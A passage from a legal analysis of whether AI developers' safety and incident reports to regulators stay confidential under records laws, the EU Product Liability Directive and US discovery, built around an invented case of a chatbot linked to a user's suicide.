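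A developer would rely mainly on the exemption for information given in confidence. It applies if the government obtained the information from someone else and that person could successfully sue over its release. The exemption is absolute, but the public interest still matters indirectly, because a court would not find a breach of confidence if the public interest in disclosure was strong enough. A written agreement between the developer and the institute would make the duty of confidence easier to prove.

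The institute's own test results are harder to fit into this exemption because the government produced them. If its researchers found that a model encouraged self-harm, the department might have to argue that publishing the finding would harm the developer's commercial interests, and then weigh that harm against the public interest. For tests involving weapons or cyberattacks, it could use the national security exemption. An absolute exemption also covers information that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them.

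The department has a practical reason to protect voluntary disclosures. A developer that objected to publication could stop cooperating because, unlike the platforms in the X case, it has no legal duty to continue.

### Federal agencies in the United States

In the United States, some developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, test their models under voluntary agreements. The federal Freedom of Information Act applies to the Center's records. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets, and commercial or financial information obtained from a person that is "privileged or confidential".

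Until 2019, courts often required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned this requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Argus Leader, a newspaper in South Dakota, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received each year in food stamps, the government benefit that helps poor households buy groceries. A trade association for grocers fought the release. The Court ruled for the association, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when:

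- its owner customarily and actually keeps it private; and
- the owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The Court did not decide whether the exemption would still apply without an assurance of confidentiality. A developer that gets that assurance in writing before submitting its report avoids the question.

All three items in the invented report would probably qualify. "Commercial" has a broad meaning here, and a federal appeals court held in 1983 that it can include health and safety data about medical products. Exemption 4 also does not require officials to weigh the public interest in a safety finding. Since 2016, agencies that withhold information have also had to foresee that its release would harm an interest the exemption protects, but courts have disagreed about what this adds to the Argus Leader test.

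Several leading developers publish long documents with test results when they launch a model. A developer that regularly publishes its self-harm figures will struggle to show that it customarily keeps such figures private, while a more secretive competitor would not. The test therefore gives companies a small reason to publish less, even though the law is meant to increase transparency.

Exemption 4 also covers only information "obtained from a person", and the government doesn't count as a person. As in Britain, an agency's own test results are therefore less protected from disclosure than the developer's submission, unless releasing the results would reveal what the developer supplied.

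### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. SB 53 exempts both kinds of document from the California Public Records Act, along with reports from employees the law protects as whistleblowers. Officials don't have to consider whether release would cause harm, and applicants can't obtain the documents by arguing that release is in the public interest.

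The public gets other information instead. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of some risk assessments. They may redact these to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report on incidents. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so a journalist could learn that several incidents had occurred but not which company reported them.

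The Office of Emergency Services may forward reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. A federal agency that received a report would apply federal law, and Exemption 4 would probably keep the report secret. The California exemption governs requests from the public, so it doesn't determine what a developer must hand over in discovery.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. The amended Act appears to follow California in exempting these reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law. The Freedom of Information Law already lets agencies withhold company information if its release would seriously damage the company's competitive position.

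SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act separate what the public may read from what the regulator receives, so officials don't have to negotiate over each page. This separation also prevents anyone outside government from using a records request to check whether the published summary matches the confidential report.

| Regime | Developer's main protection | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
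| Sweden, supervision (proposed) | Secrecy if release would harm the company | Yes |
| Sweden, Article 73 incident reports (proposed) | Secrecy unless release is clearly harmless | No |
| Germany | Consent needed to release business secrets; supervision exemption | No |
| Netherlands | Business data given in confidence | No, but it can for other sensitive data |
| Ireland | Commercial and confidentiality exemptions; EU secrecy rules | Yes for most commercial information, but not if EU law prohibits release |
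| United Kingdom | Duty of confidence; commercial interests | Yes, indirectly for confidences |
| United States, federal | Exemption 4 | No |
| California, SB 53 | Full exemption for incident reports and internal-use risk summaries | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Apparently a similar exemption | Apparently not |

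## What must a developer hand over to an injured person in Europe?

A court can order a developer to produce its own copy of a safety report, so people who sue the developer don't need a records law. In the EU, the main law for such a claim is the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause, and gives people who claim compensation a right to ask for evidence. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

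### Liability without fault

Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Recital 30 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains that the test concerns the safety that the public at large may expect, not what one particular user expected. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including some kinds of misuse and the way children behave. A manufacturer can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable danger in a warning.

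The Directive treats software as a product. Under Recital 13, software includes AI systems, whether they run on a user's device or in the cloud, and the companies that provide them count as manufacturers. The Directive also covers a free chatbot if a company offers it as part of its business. It exempts free and open-source software only if the makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

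The recital refers to AI systems, whereas the AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose *models*. A developer that offers its own chatbot provides both. If another company builds an app on the model, the developer may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the injured person can then claim the full amount from either company. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the app's design or in the app maker's instructions. In that dispute, both companies would want to show what the model did before the app maker added anything, which a Model Report describes.

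Chatbot developers have another possible defence, because recital 13 says that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's words are information too. An injured user would answer that the complaint concerns the software that produced the words and the filter that should have stopped them. The user seems to have the better argument, since under recital 32 manufacturers are expected to design software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour.

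### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the Directive. Heirs and insurers can take over an injured person's claim, and relatives who suffer because of the injury can also claim if national law allows it. As a company, Hugging Face could not use the Directive to sue OpenAI over the break-in.

The Directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
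- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

A person who loses money, privacy or a job opportunity without suffering any of this harm has to rely on other laws. National law determines compensation for pain and suffering. Neither a contract nor national law may cap the manufacturer's liability.

Many developers of advanced models are based in the United States. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. Article 54 of the AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative for their general-purpose models. The representative must keep the technical documentation available for ten years. On the Directive's wording, that representative could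 be sued for compensation and would already hold the model's documentation.

### Which products, and in which countries?

The Directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026". A correction in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December", closing a one-day gap. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and it has no rules on disclosing evidence.

A chatbot that launched in October 2026 could still come under the new rules if its developer later modifies it substantially through an update, because the law would then treat it as a new product. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, an update is substantial if it increases the danger and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee. A developer that described likely changes in its first Model Report could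 cite that report to argue that an update was not substantial.

EU countries have to write the Directive into their own law by 9 December. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 countries, found:

| Progress by August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Complete | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
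| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since enacted its new law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government promulgated on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria published a draft in October but had no government bill before parliament as of 4 December. Other countries may also have made progress since August.

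If a country is late in writing the Directive into national law, an injured person there can't simply rely on the Directive against a company, because directives bind governments. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

No court has decided a case under the new rules, and Wolf Theiss expects the first decisions to take some time (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026). The rest of this section therefore relies on the directive's text and recitals, and on rulings on other laws.

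### How a claimant gets evidence

Article 9 sets out when a court must order the defendant to disclose evidence.

**The claimant must already be suing.** Article 9 doesn't let people inspect a developer's files to decide whether to sue, although some countries have their own rules for that stage.

**The claim must be plausible.** The claimant has to present enough facts and evidence to support it. This is less than proof, but a claimant who merely suspects that a chatbot caused harm will probably fail. The best starting point would usually be the conversations, and a living user can request a copy from the developer under EU data protection law without suing. That law doesn't protect the data of people who have died, so relatives depend on national law. Germany's highest civil court held in 2018 that parents could inherit access to their dead daughter's Facebook account, and the same reasoning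 could apply to a chatbot account.

**The evidence must be relevant and at the defendant's disposal.** Test logs on the developer's servers clearly qualify. If the family sues only a European representative, it may have to argue that documents held by the American parent company are at the representative's disposal. Article 9 doesn't cover evidence that only third parties hold, such as an outside evaluator's notes or the AI Office's test results. A court can order disclosure of that evidence only if national rules allow it.

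The defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has, as the European Parliament and Council state in recital 42. The court can also require evidence in a form that is easy to find and understand, if the cost is proportionate. A claimant who receives two million lines of test logs could therefore ask the developer for a table of the relevant results.

A developer gains less by keeping its Model Report vague, because a court can order it to write a clear explanation of the results for the claimant. If the report already explains the results clearly, the court can order the developer to hand it over instead, which takes little work.

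**Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate.** Under the recitals, courts should prevent unfocused searches. A request for every email about safety would probably fail, while a request for tests of the model's responses to users who mention self-harm would have a good chance of succeeding. The Directive lets national law determine how precisely claimants must describe what they want.

**Trade secrets are protected, but they are not automatically exempt from disclosure.** The court must weigh the interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, in keeping information confidential. If it orders disclosure of a trade secret, it can restrict who reads the document or attends the hearing, or provide a redacted version.

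The German government's bill, as printed by the Bundestag, applies the protective measures from Germany's trade secrets law. Under these, a court can restrict a document to a small group of people, which must include at least one person from each side as well as the lawyers. A family could therefore learn how a developer's filter works but face a penalty for telling anyone outside the group.

In its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), DIHK, Germany's national association of chambers of commerce, objected that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure. It warned of attempts to fish for evidence and called for stronger safeguards for trade secrets. The rules are a large change for countries where parties have traditionally had little duty to give their opponents evidence. According to Reed Smith,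 Belgium's government also acknowledges that the Directive goes beyond the country's existing rules. The plausibility and proportionality tests already address much of DIHK's concern about fishing, though how well they work will depend on the judges.

Under recital 42, courts should protect information covered by legal professional privilege, such as legal advice. In many EU countries, however, that privilege doesn't cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers, so a developer that asks an employed lawyer whether to report a danger may have to disclose the answer.

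The developer can also request evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence. In a case about a chatbot, the developer might ask for medical records or the user's conversations with other chatbots.

#### What happens to the documents afterwards

National law determines whether a family can pass a test result to a newspaper, because Article 9 doesn't restrict what claimants may do with ordinary documents they receive. The result may become public anyway, because court hearings are often open and EU countries must publish final appeal judgments under the Directive. Restrictions on trade secrets can continue after the case ends, so an embarrassing figure that isn't a trade secret is more likely to become public than the design of a filter.

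### When the court presumes a defect

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, but Article 10 provides several shortcuts. The developer can rebut each of them.

If the defendant doesn't disclose relevant evidence under Article 9, the court presumes that the product was defective. The European Parliament and Council describe this as an incentive to comply. Under the German government's bill, the presumption applies only if the defendant disobeys a court order, so a developer could refuse the family's written requests for evidence until a court orders disclosure.

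This makes withholding a document risky only if somebody notices, and a claimant who has never heard of a test can't complain that its results are missing. A Model Report could help because it mentions the tests the developer ran, so the family's lawyers could compare it with the logs they receive. If the developer left a test out of the report, the lawyers would have to find out about it some other way.

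The outcome is less clear if the developer has deleted the logs. The developer could argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything, because the logs are no longer at its disposal. Recital 43 leaves penalties for non-compliance to national law, and many courts can draw conclusions from the destruction of evidence. A signatory of the Code of Practice would also struggle to explain why it no longer had records it had promised to keep for five or ten years. These retention periods matter because a claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and must sue within ten years of the product reaching the market. For injuries that are slow to appear, the outer limit is 25 years.

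A court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. If a chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, the user's family might see that as an obvious malfunction, but the developer could reply that a long conversation is open to interpretation.

Claimants in AI cases may rely more on the presumption for complex products. Under it, a court presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, even after disclosure, faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it. Under the recitals, which give machine learning as an example of complex technology, claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to show these difficulties. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether the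 Directive allows that.

A presumption of defect isn't enough to win a case, because the defect must also have caused the damage. The court presumes that it did if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, or if causation is likely but excessively difficult to prove.

### Do the AI Act's duties count as safety requirements?

A court must also presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. If the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models count as such requirements, a developer that tells the AI Office about a breach creates evidence that could trigger the presumption.

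The wording causes some difficulty for claimants because the test is whether the *product* complied, whereas many duties in the AI Act concern what the company does. For example, reporting an incident two weeks late does not make a developer's chatbot less safe. The recitals partly resolve this by treating a product as non-compliant if it lacks a legally required means of logging how it operates. A record-keeping duty can therefore count if it requires the product itself to have certain features.

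The purpose of the duties is another problem. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market or on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, and by its ability to spread at scale. A developer could argue that the Act is meant to prevent disasters, and that one family's loss isn't a disaster. The family could answer that a chatbot with millions of users harms public health by harming many individuals in the same way. That answer seems reasonable if the developer itself listed self-harm as a systemic risk, but weaker if it reported self-harm only as a minor safety problem.

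| Duty or promise | Could a breach create the presumption in a claim about self-harm? |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Unlikely, because these concern records and copyright |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | Arguable, especially if the developer left a known risk without safeguards |
| Protecting the model against theft and attacks | Only if an attack led to the harm |
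| Reporting serious incidents | Unlikely, because this concerns conduct after the harm |
| Promises in the Code of Practice | No, because signing is voluntary |
| Ban on harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people | Yes, if the claimant can prove all its conditions |

The last row refers to Article 5 of the AI Act, which applies to all AI systems. It forbids certain techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Article 5 fits the wording of the presumption much better than the duties on models do, but a family that could prove such a breach might need little help from a presumption.

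On balance, a claimant could make a serious argument only about the duty to mitigate systemic risks. A court may still treat a breach of the other duties as relevant, because Article 7 requires it to consider all the circumstances, including relevant safety requirements. The Code might also be some evidence of what careful developers do, though breaching it creates no presumption.

### How a frank report affects the developer's defence

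If a developer reports a danger to the AI Office and the AI Office makes it restrict the model, Article 7 requires the court to take that restriction into account, along with any recalls or other safety interventions by an authority or the company. Under the recitals, an intervention doesn't by itself create a presumption of defect. A product also isn't defective merely because the manufacturer later released a better version or an update. A developer therefore doesn't concede the case by fixing a fault and reporting the fix, although the claimant can use the report as evidence of what was wrong with the earlier version.

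The developer gets no immunity if the AI Office reads the report and does nothing. The developer could tell the court that the regulator saw the figures and didn't object, but the court might not infer much from that, because the AI Office doesn't approve models before launch. Following the law is a defence only if the law's requirements caused the defect.

Manufacturers traditionally had another defence, that the defect arose only after they had sold the product. The Directive largely removes this defence for software that remains within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can update its chatbot stays liable for defects caused by updates, or by a lack of the updates needed to keep it safe. This makes an old report more damaging if the developer didn't act on it. For example, a report from March that identifies a danger could support a claim about an injury in October.

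Candour most affects the defence based on the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under this defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under its control. A Model Report that describes the defect defeats this defence, because the developer had already discovered it.

The defence can still fail if the developer leaves the danger out of the report. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge that was objectively accessible, not what the particular company knew. A developer that never tested for self-harm would therefore lose if standard tests would have revealed the problem. Omitting the danger helps the developer only by making it harder for the claimant to show that the problem was discoverable, and the developer has the burden of proof on this point. A report showing that it had run every reasonable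 test and found nothing would help it more.

A confidential report might affect competitors differently, by helping them defend themselves against claims. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that knowledge counts against a producer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. If one developer tells the AI Office about a new danger in a report nobody else can read, a second developer could argue that this knowledge wasn't accessible to it. Publishing the report would weaken that argument and make the second developer easier to sue.

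According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

### Does the Directive exempt regulatory submissions?

Articles 9 to 11 contain no exemption for Model Reports, incident reports or other documents that a company wrote for a regulator. Article 9 covers "relevant evidence" without distinguishing these from pre-existing documents, so the developer's copy of its Model Report is open to disclosure on the same terms as an engineer's email.

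Lawmakers could have written an exemption here, as they did in a 2014 directive on compensation for cartel victims, which protects cartel members' confessions from disclosure. Because they didn't, it is harder for a developer to argue that a similar protection is implied.

The developer can still ask the court to refuse a particular request. It would probably rely on Article 9(4), which requires the court to consider third parties' interests as well as those of the developer and the claimant. The AI Office is a third party with an interest in receiving full reports, and the Commission might support the developer by telling the court so. But the court would have to weigh that interest against the claimant's need for the particular document, rather than exempt every submission.

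The claimant may have little need for the Model Report if the logs already contain the same facts. A judge could order disclosure of the logs first, and of the report only if the logs prove impossible to understand. This would give the report some protection without changing the law. It would also take up the family's time and require them to pay expert fees, burdens the wealthier side can bear more easily.

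An EU country probably couldn't create a general exemption from disclosure on its own. Article 3 forbids national rules that diverge from the Directive and give consumers more or less protection, unless the Directive permits them. A government could argue that it was only regulating procedure, because disclosure is partly "in accordance with national law". But a rule that kept a whole category of relevant documents from claimants would be hard to reconcile with their right under Article 9, so changing EU law would be safer.

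### The family's claim

In the invented example, the developer launches its chatbot in March 2027, and a user in Germany dies by suicide after weeks of long conversations with it. The family has the user's conversations and sues the developer for funeral costs, the loss of the user's financial support, and grief.

The conversations show the chatbot encouraging self-harm, so the claim is plausible. The family asks for the Model Report, tests of the model's behaviour in similar conversations, and records of how the filter performed.

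| Item | Would the court order disclosure? | Who could see it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Self-harm in 3% of long conversations | Very likely | The family, and perhaps the public after a hearing or judgment |
| (b) How the filter works | Likely, as far as needed to explain its failure | A small group, including someone from the family |
| (c) Two staff members advised delay | Uncertain under the Directive | The family, if the court orders it |

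The developer's best answer to (a) is that a 3% failure rate in testing doesn't mean that 3% of real users were in danger, because test conversations often imitate users at high risk or try to provoke a failure. A full report would explain this, unlike a bare number in a spreadsheet. The court then has to decide what the public may expect from a chatbot that the developer knew vulnerable people would use. Even with the explanation, a 3% failure rate on this subject would be hard to defend.

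Item (c) is less useful to the family than it looks, because liability under the Directive doesn't depend on fault. It makes no difference whether the managers ignored a warning or never received one, so the developer could say that the family doesn't need item (c) to prove a defect. But if the developer also argues that nobody could have discovered the problem, the employees' advice becomes directly relevant, because they had apparently noticed it. A developer with embarrassing internal warnings might therefore not raise that defence.

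The family could also claim under German negligence law, which the Directive leaves intact, and what the managers knew would then matter a great deal. This kind of case will be familiar to American readers, and it is one reason a remark that matters little under the Directive could be much more damaging in US discovery.

If the developer disobeys an order to disclose the logs, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The developer can still try to prove otherwise, although it would have little evidence without the logs. If it discloses the logs, the family has to prove the defect or rely on one of the other presumptions.

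Causation may be the hardest part of the case. The developer would probably point to the user's medical history and argue that the user might have died anyway. The family could argue that self-harm is the typical result of a chatbot that encourages it, or that the complexity of the case makes full proof excessively difficult. The Model Report would help to establish the defect, but the family would need the conversations, and probably a psychiatrist's evidence, to show what happened to this user.

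### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped claimants who rely on fault, including companies. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. A person could have applied for an order before suing if the provider had refused a request for the evidence. If the provider disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

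The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who aren't yet ready to sue must therefore rely on national procedure to get evidence. The withdrawal changes less for claims about general-purpose models, since the proposed disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems.

### Actions by consumer bodies

A family may not have the money to sue a large developer. A 2020 EU directive on representative actions lets consumer organisations and other government-approved bodies sue on behalf of a group of consumers. The directive covers claims about defective products, and the AI Act extended it to cover breaches of that Act.

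Consumer bodies can seek compensation for consumers or ask a court to stop unlawful conduct. To get an order stopping the conduct, they don't have to prove that anyone suffered loss or that the company acted carelessly. A consumer body could therefore sue over a breach of the AI Act that harms consumers' collective interests before any injured person is ready to go to court.

The evidence rule also goes further than Article 9 in covering third parties. If the body presents the evidence it can reasonably obtain and identifies more held by the defendant or a third party, the court can order either of them to disclose it, subject to rules on confidentiality and proportionality. An outside company that tested the chatbot might have to hand over its results. A consumer body would also have more reason than a single family to publish what it learned, as far as the court allowed.

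### Asking the Commission

A national court can't order the AI Office to disclose documents as it could an ordinary third party, because the Office is part of the Commission and EU law protects the Commission's archives. The court can ask the Commission for help under the Zwartveld ruling, in which the Court of Justice held that this protection isn't absolute. The Dutch judge in that case wanted to read the Commission inspectors' reports and question the inspectors. To refuse, the Commission would have to show that disclosure would interfere with the EU's functioning and independence.

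Zwartveld was a criminal inquiry, but the later Postbank case (1996) suggests that the duty extends to civil claims. It arose from Dutch lawsuits in which companies wanted to use a confidential Commission document about banks. The EU's lower court held that professional secrecy doesn't prevent the Commission from sending such documents to national courts, which must then protect the business secrets in them. Both rulings predate the AI Act, and the Commission could argue that Article 78 is stricter.

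This route is most useful for getting the AI Office's own test results, which the developer may not have. But the family needs a judge who is willing to write to Brussels, and a reply could take a long time.

### Weighing trade secrets after Dun & Bradstreet

Austria tried to give trade secrets blanket protection through a rule that generally excluded access to personal data if access would endanger a business secret. A mobile phone company there refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked how the check worked, the credit company cited trade secrecy.

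In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that EU data protection law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. A complicated formula or a copy of the algorithm isn't enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

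The ruling concerns a person's right to an explanation of an automated decision, so it doesn't directly govern a compensation claim about a chatbot. But it supports the same approach as Article 9, under which the judge examines the secret before deciding who else may see it. A developer that wants to withhold the design of its filter from the family should therefore expect to show it to the court.

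## Can a United States court order production of what was told to the AI Office?

An American court can order a developer in the United States to produce its own copy of a Model Report it sent to the AI Office. Many of the most advanced developers are American companies, and people who say that AI products harmed them have sued in American courts. No American court appears to have ruled on a request for such a report yet. The closest precedents are competition cases in which claimants sought what companies had told the European Commission. Judges ordered disclosure in some of those cases and refused it in others.

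### What discovery reaches

In federal courts, each side can request any document that is relevant to a claim or defence, unless it is privileged or the request is out of proportion to the needs of the case. This covers documents in a party's possession or control, including those it also sent to a foreign regulator. California's state courts, which are handling many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT, allow broader requests, which only have to concern the subject of the case and seem likely to lead to usable evidence.

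| | Disclosure order under the Product Liability Directive | American discovery |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The claimant asks the court for an order | Lawyers send requests straight to the other side |
| What the claimant needs | Facts and evidence that make the claim plausible | A complaint that states a valid legal claim |
| Evidence held by third parties | Only if national rules allow it | Available by subpoena |
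| Questioning staff under oath before trial | Not covered | Allowed, in a "deposition" |
| Documents withheld as privileged | National law decides | The party normally has to list them |

If the family in the invented example sued in California, their lawyers could depose the people who tested the chatbot and ask whether anyone had wanted to delay the launch. The family could then learn of the two employees' advice even if the developer had left it out of the Model Report. Senior managers might have to answer such questions too. Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits* reports that a federal judge in California rejected Meta's attempt to block its chief executive's deposition.

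Discovery can also cover an enormous number of pre-existing documents. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, which the law firm Anderson Kill describes as a very small sample of the billions that OpenAI keeps. A family could ask for similar records to find out how often a chatbot had encouraged self-harm.

### What judges did with documents given to the Commission

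Under the Commission's leniency programme, a company that confesses to taking part in a cartel can avoid a fine or pay a smaller one. American claimants want these confessions because a successful competition claim can win them three times their losses. The company usually argues that the court should refuse to order production out of "comity", the respect that courts show for the laws and interests of other countries.

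The Supreme Court discussed how to weigh comity in 1987 in *Aérospatiale*, a case about the crash of a French-built plane in Iowa. Judges consider:

1. how important the documents are to the lawsuit;
2. how specific the request is;
3. whether the information originated in the United States;
4. whether the claimant can get the information in another way;
5. how much refusal would harm American interests, and how much production would harm the foreign state's interests.

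Hausfeld's *The role of comity in antitrust discovery*, a law firm's survey of the cases, notes that courts have treated the fifth factor as the most important but have reached different results on it.

| Case | Documents requested | Who wrote them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins (2002) | Submissions to foreign authorities | The companies | Production ordered |
| Rubber Chemicals (2007) | Correspondence about a confession | The company's lawyers and the Commission | Refused |
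| Payment Card (2010) | Formal charges and a recording of a hearing | The Commission | Refused |
| Flat Panel (2011) | Questions from the Commission and the answers, plus documents given to Japan's authority | The Commission and Hitachi | Refused |
| Qualcomm (2017) | Submissions to American, European and Korean authorities | Other companies | Production ordered |

In the Vitamins case, buyers who accused vitamin makers of fixing prices asked for what the companies had told several foreign authorities. The Commission intervened, but the court still allowed discovery of communications from a leniency application, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The companies had volunteered the documents, and Hausfeld reports that they couldn't show that the authorities had expressly guaranteed confidentiality. The court also found that some of the information came from the United States and that the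 buyers couldn't get it elsewhere. It doubted that production would do the Commission much harm, partly because of expert testimony.

The Commission began to let companies in cartel cases confess orally, so that they would have no written confession for an American court to demand. This helped only partly because, according to the law firm WilmerHale, the Commission still conducts these cases mostly in writing, and its formal charges and written questions include the content of confessions.

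In Rubber Chemicals, the manufacturer Kumho accused Flexsys of conspiring to keep it out of the American market. Flexsys's European affiliate had confessed to taking part in a cartel, and Kumho wanted the affiliate's correspondence with the European Commission. Flexsys had already produced every business record that the affiliate had given the Commission, as well as its papers from an American investigation. A Commission director wrote to the court that protecting the correspondence was "indispensable" to the leniency programme.

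Magistrate Judge Zimmerman (2007), in *In Re Rubber Chemicals Antitrust Litigation*, refused Kumho's request for the correspondence. The lawyers and officials had written the documents in Europe, and Kumho could already read a detailed 106-page decision about the cartel. Zimmerman read the correspondence privately and found no mention of Kumho or of any plan to exclude anyone from the American market. The judge therefore weighed a strong objection from the Commission against very little benefit to Kumho. In a footnote, Zimmerman warned that the analysis might change if the affiliate denied in the American case what it had admitted in Europe.

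The Payment Card ruling concerned two documents that the Commission had created while investigating Visa and MasterCard. A magistrate judge ordered the companies to produce them, but a more senior judge overturned the order, finding that confidentiality encourages third parties to cooperate with the Commission. Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that had represented the Commission, cautioned clients against reading the ruling too broadly in *US Court Rules That Confidential European Commission Documents Are Not Discoverable* (2010). The ruling didn't cover documents that companies write for the Commission, so companies would still need to be careful about what they put in such documents.

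The same judge said that the claimants were entitled to the defendants' existing business documents, including any that the companies had shown the Commission. Sending a pre-existing document to the Commission did not keep it from the claimants in either Rubber Chemicals or Payment Card.

Shearman & Sterling (2018) wrote that the modern trend was for US courts to refuse to order production of confidential submissions to foreign competition authorities, with the Qualcomm case as a recent exception. American buyers of chemicals for concrete are now seeking documents from the European Commission's investigation of a suspected cartel. In June 2026 the Commission warned a New York court that disclosure could "unduly interfere" with the European case (MLex, *EU has 'serious concerns' about US plaintiffs seeking concrete chemical cartel docs*, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

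### Would a Model Report get the same protection?

A Model Report by an American developer would be harder to protect than Flexsys's correspondence, which concerned a cartel in Europe. The report describes a model that Americans use, and the developer's staff probably wrote it in the United States, using tests they ran there. A request for one named report is also about as specific as a request can be.

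The developer's best argument would be that the family can get the same facts from the test logs. This argument is fairly strong for the finding that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 3% of long conversations, but weaker for the developer's explanation of why it thought the launch was acceptable, which may appear only in what it told the AI Office.

The Commission could then write to the court, as it did for Flexsys, and argue that developers will report less if American claimants can read their reports. Hausfeld concludes that judges are most likely to refuse to order production when the foreign authority itself objects and can cite a law or an express promise of confidentiality. The AI Office could cite Article 78 of the AI Act, whereas the Vitamins defendants could not show a comparable guarantee.

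A claimant would have a good answer, though, because the EU's own Product Liability Directive lets a German court order production of the same report and has no exemption for documents written for regulators. It would be strange for an American judge to protect the report more strongly than European law does. In 2011, the Court of Justice held in Pfleiderer that EU law didn't automatically bar cartel victims from reading confessions made to national authorities. A note in the National Law Review made a similar point then, predicting that the ruling would make the Commission's objections less persuasive in the United States. The EU later protected cartel confessions by law, but it hasn't done the same for safety reports.

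The developer wouldn't breach EU law by producing its own report either. *Discovery of European Commission Materials in U.S. Civil Antitrust Litigation* explains that cartel defendants often have to resist discovery because the Commission's rules forbid them to pass on material from its file. The AI Act has similar limits, but they don't cover a developer's own documents.

An American court would probably order production of a Model Report if the claimant showed why the logs weren't enough. The Commission's preliminary findings against a developer resemble its charges against Visa, and a court would probably protect them if the Commission objected.

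It is harder to predict whether a court would order production of a developer's answers to the AI Office's formal questions. The Flat Panel case is the nearest precedent, because Hitachi's answers to Commission questions were among the documents the court protected. But in that case the investigations were still under way, and the claimants already had about seven million documents from the defendants. A family that had received only a few logs could argue that its need was greater.

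A developer could also weaken its position by sending the same document to an American authority. Qualcomm wanted documents that other companies had given to both the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission. The judge doubted that the comity test applied, since copies were already in the United States. A claimant might make the same argument about an incident report a developer had filed in both Brussels and California, unless an American law protected it.

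If the developer told the jury that nobody could have foreseen a danger it had already described to the AI Office, a judge could follow Zimmerman's footnote and decide that the claimant needed the report after all.

### American evidence for European cases

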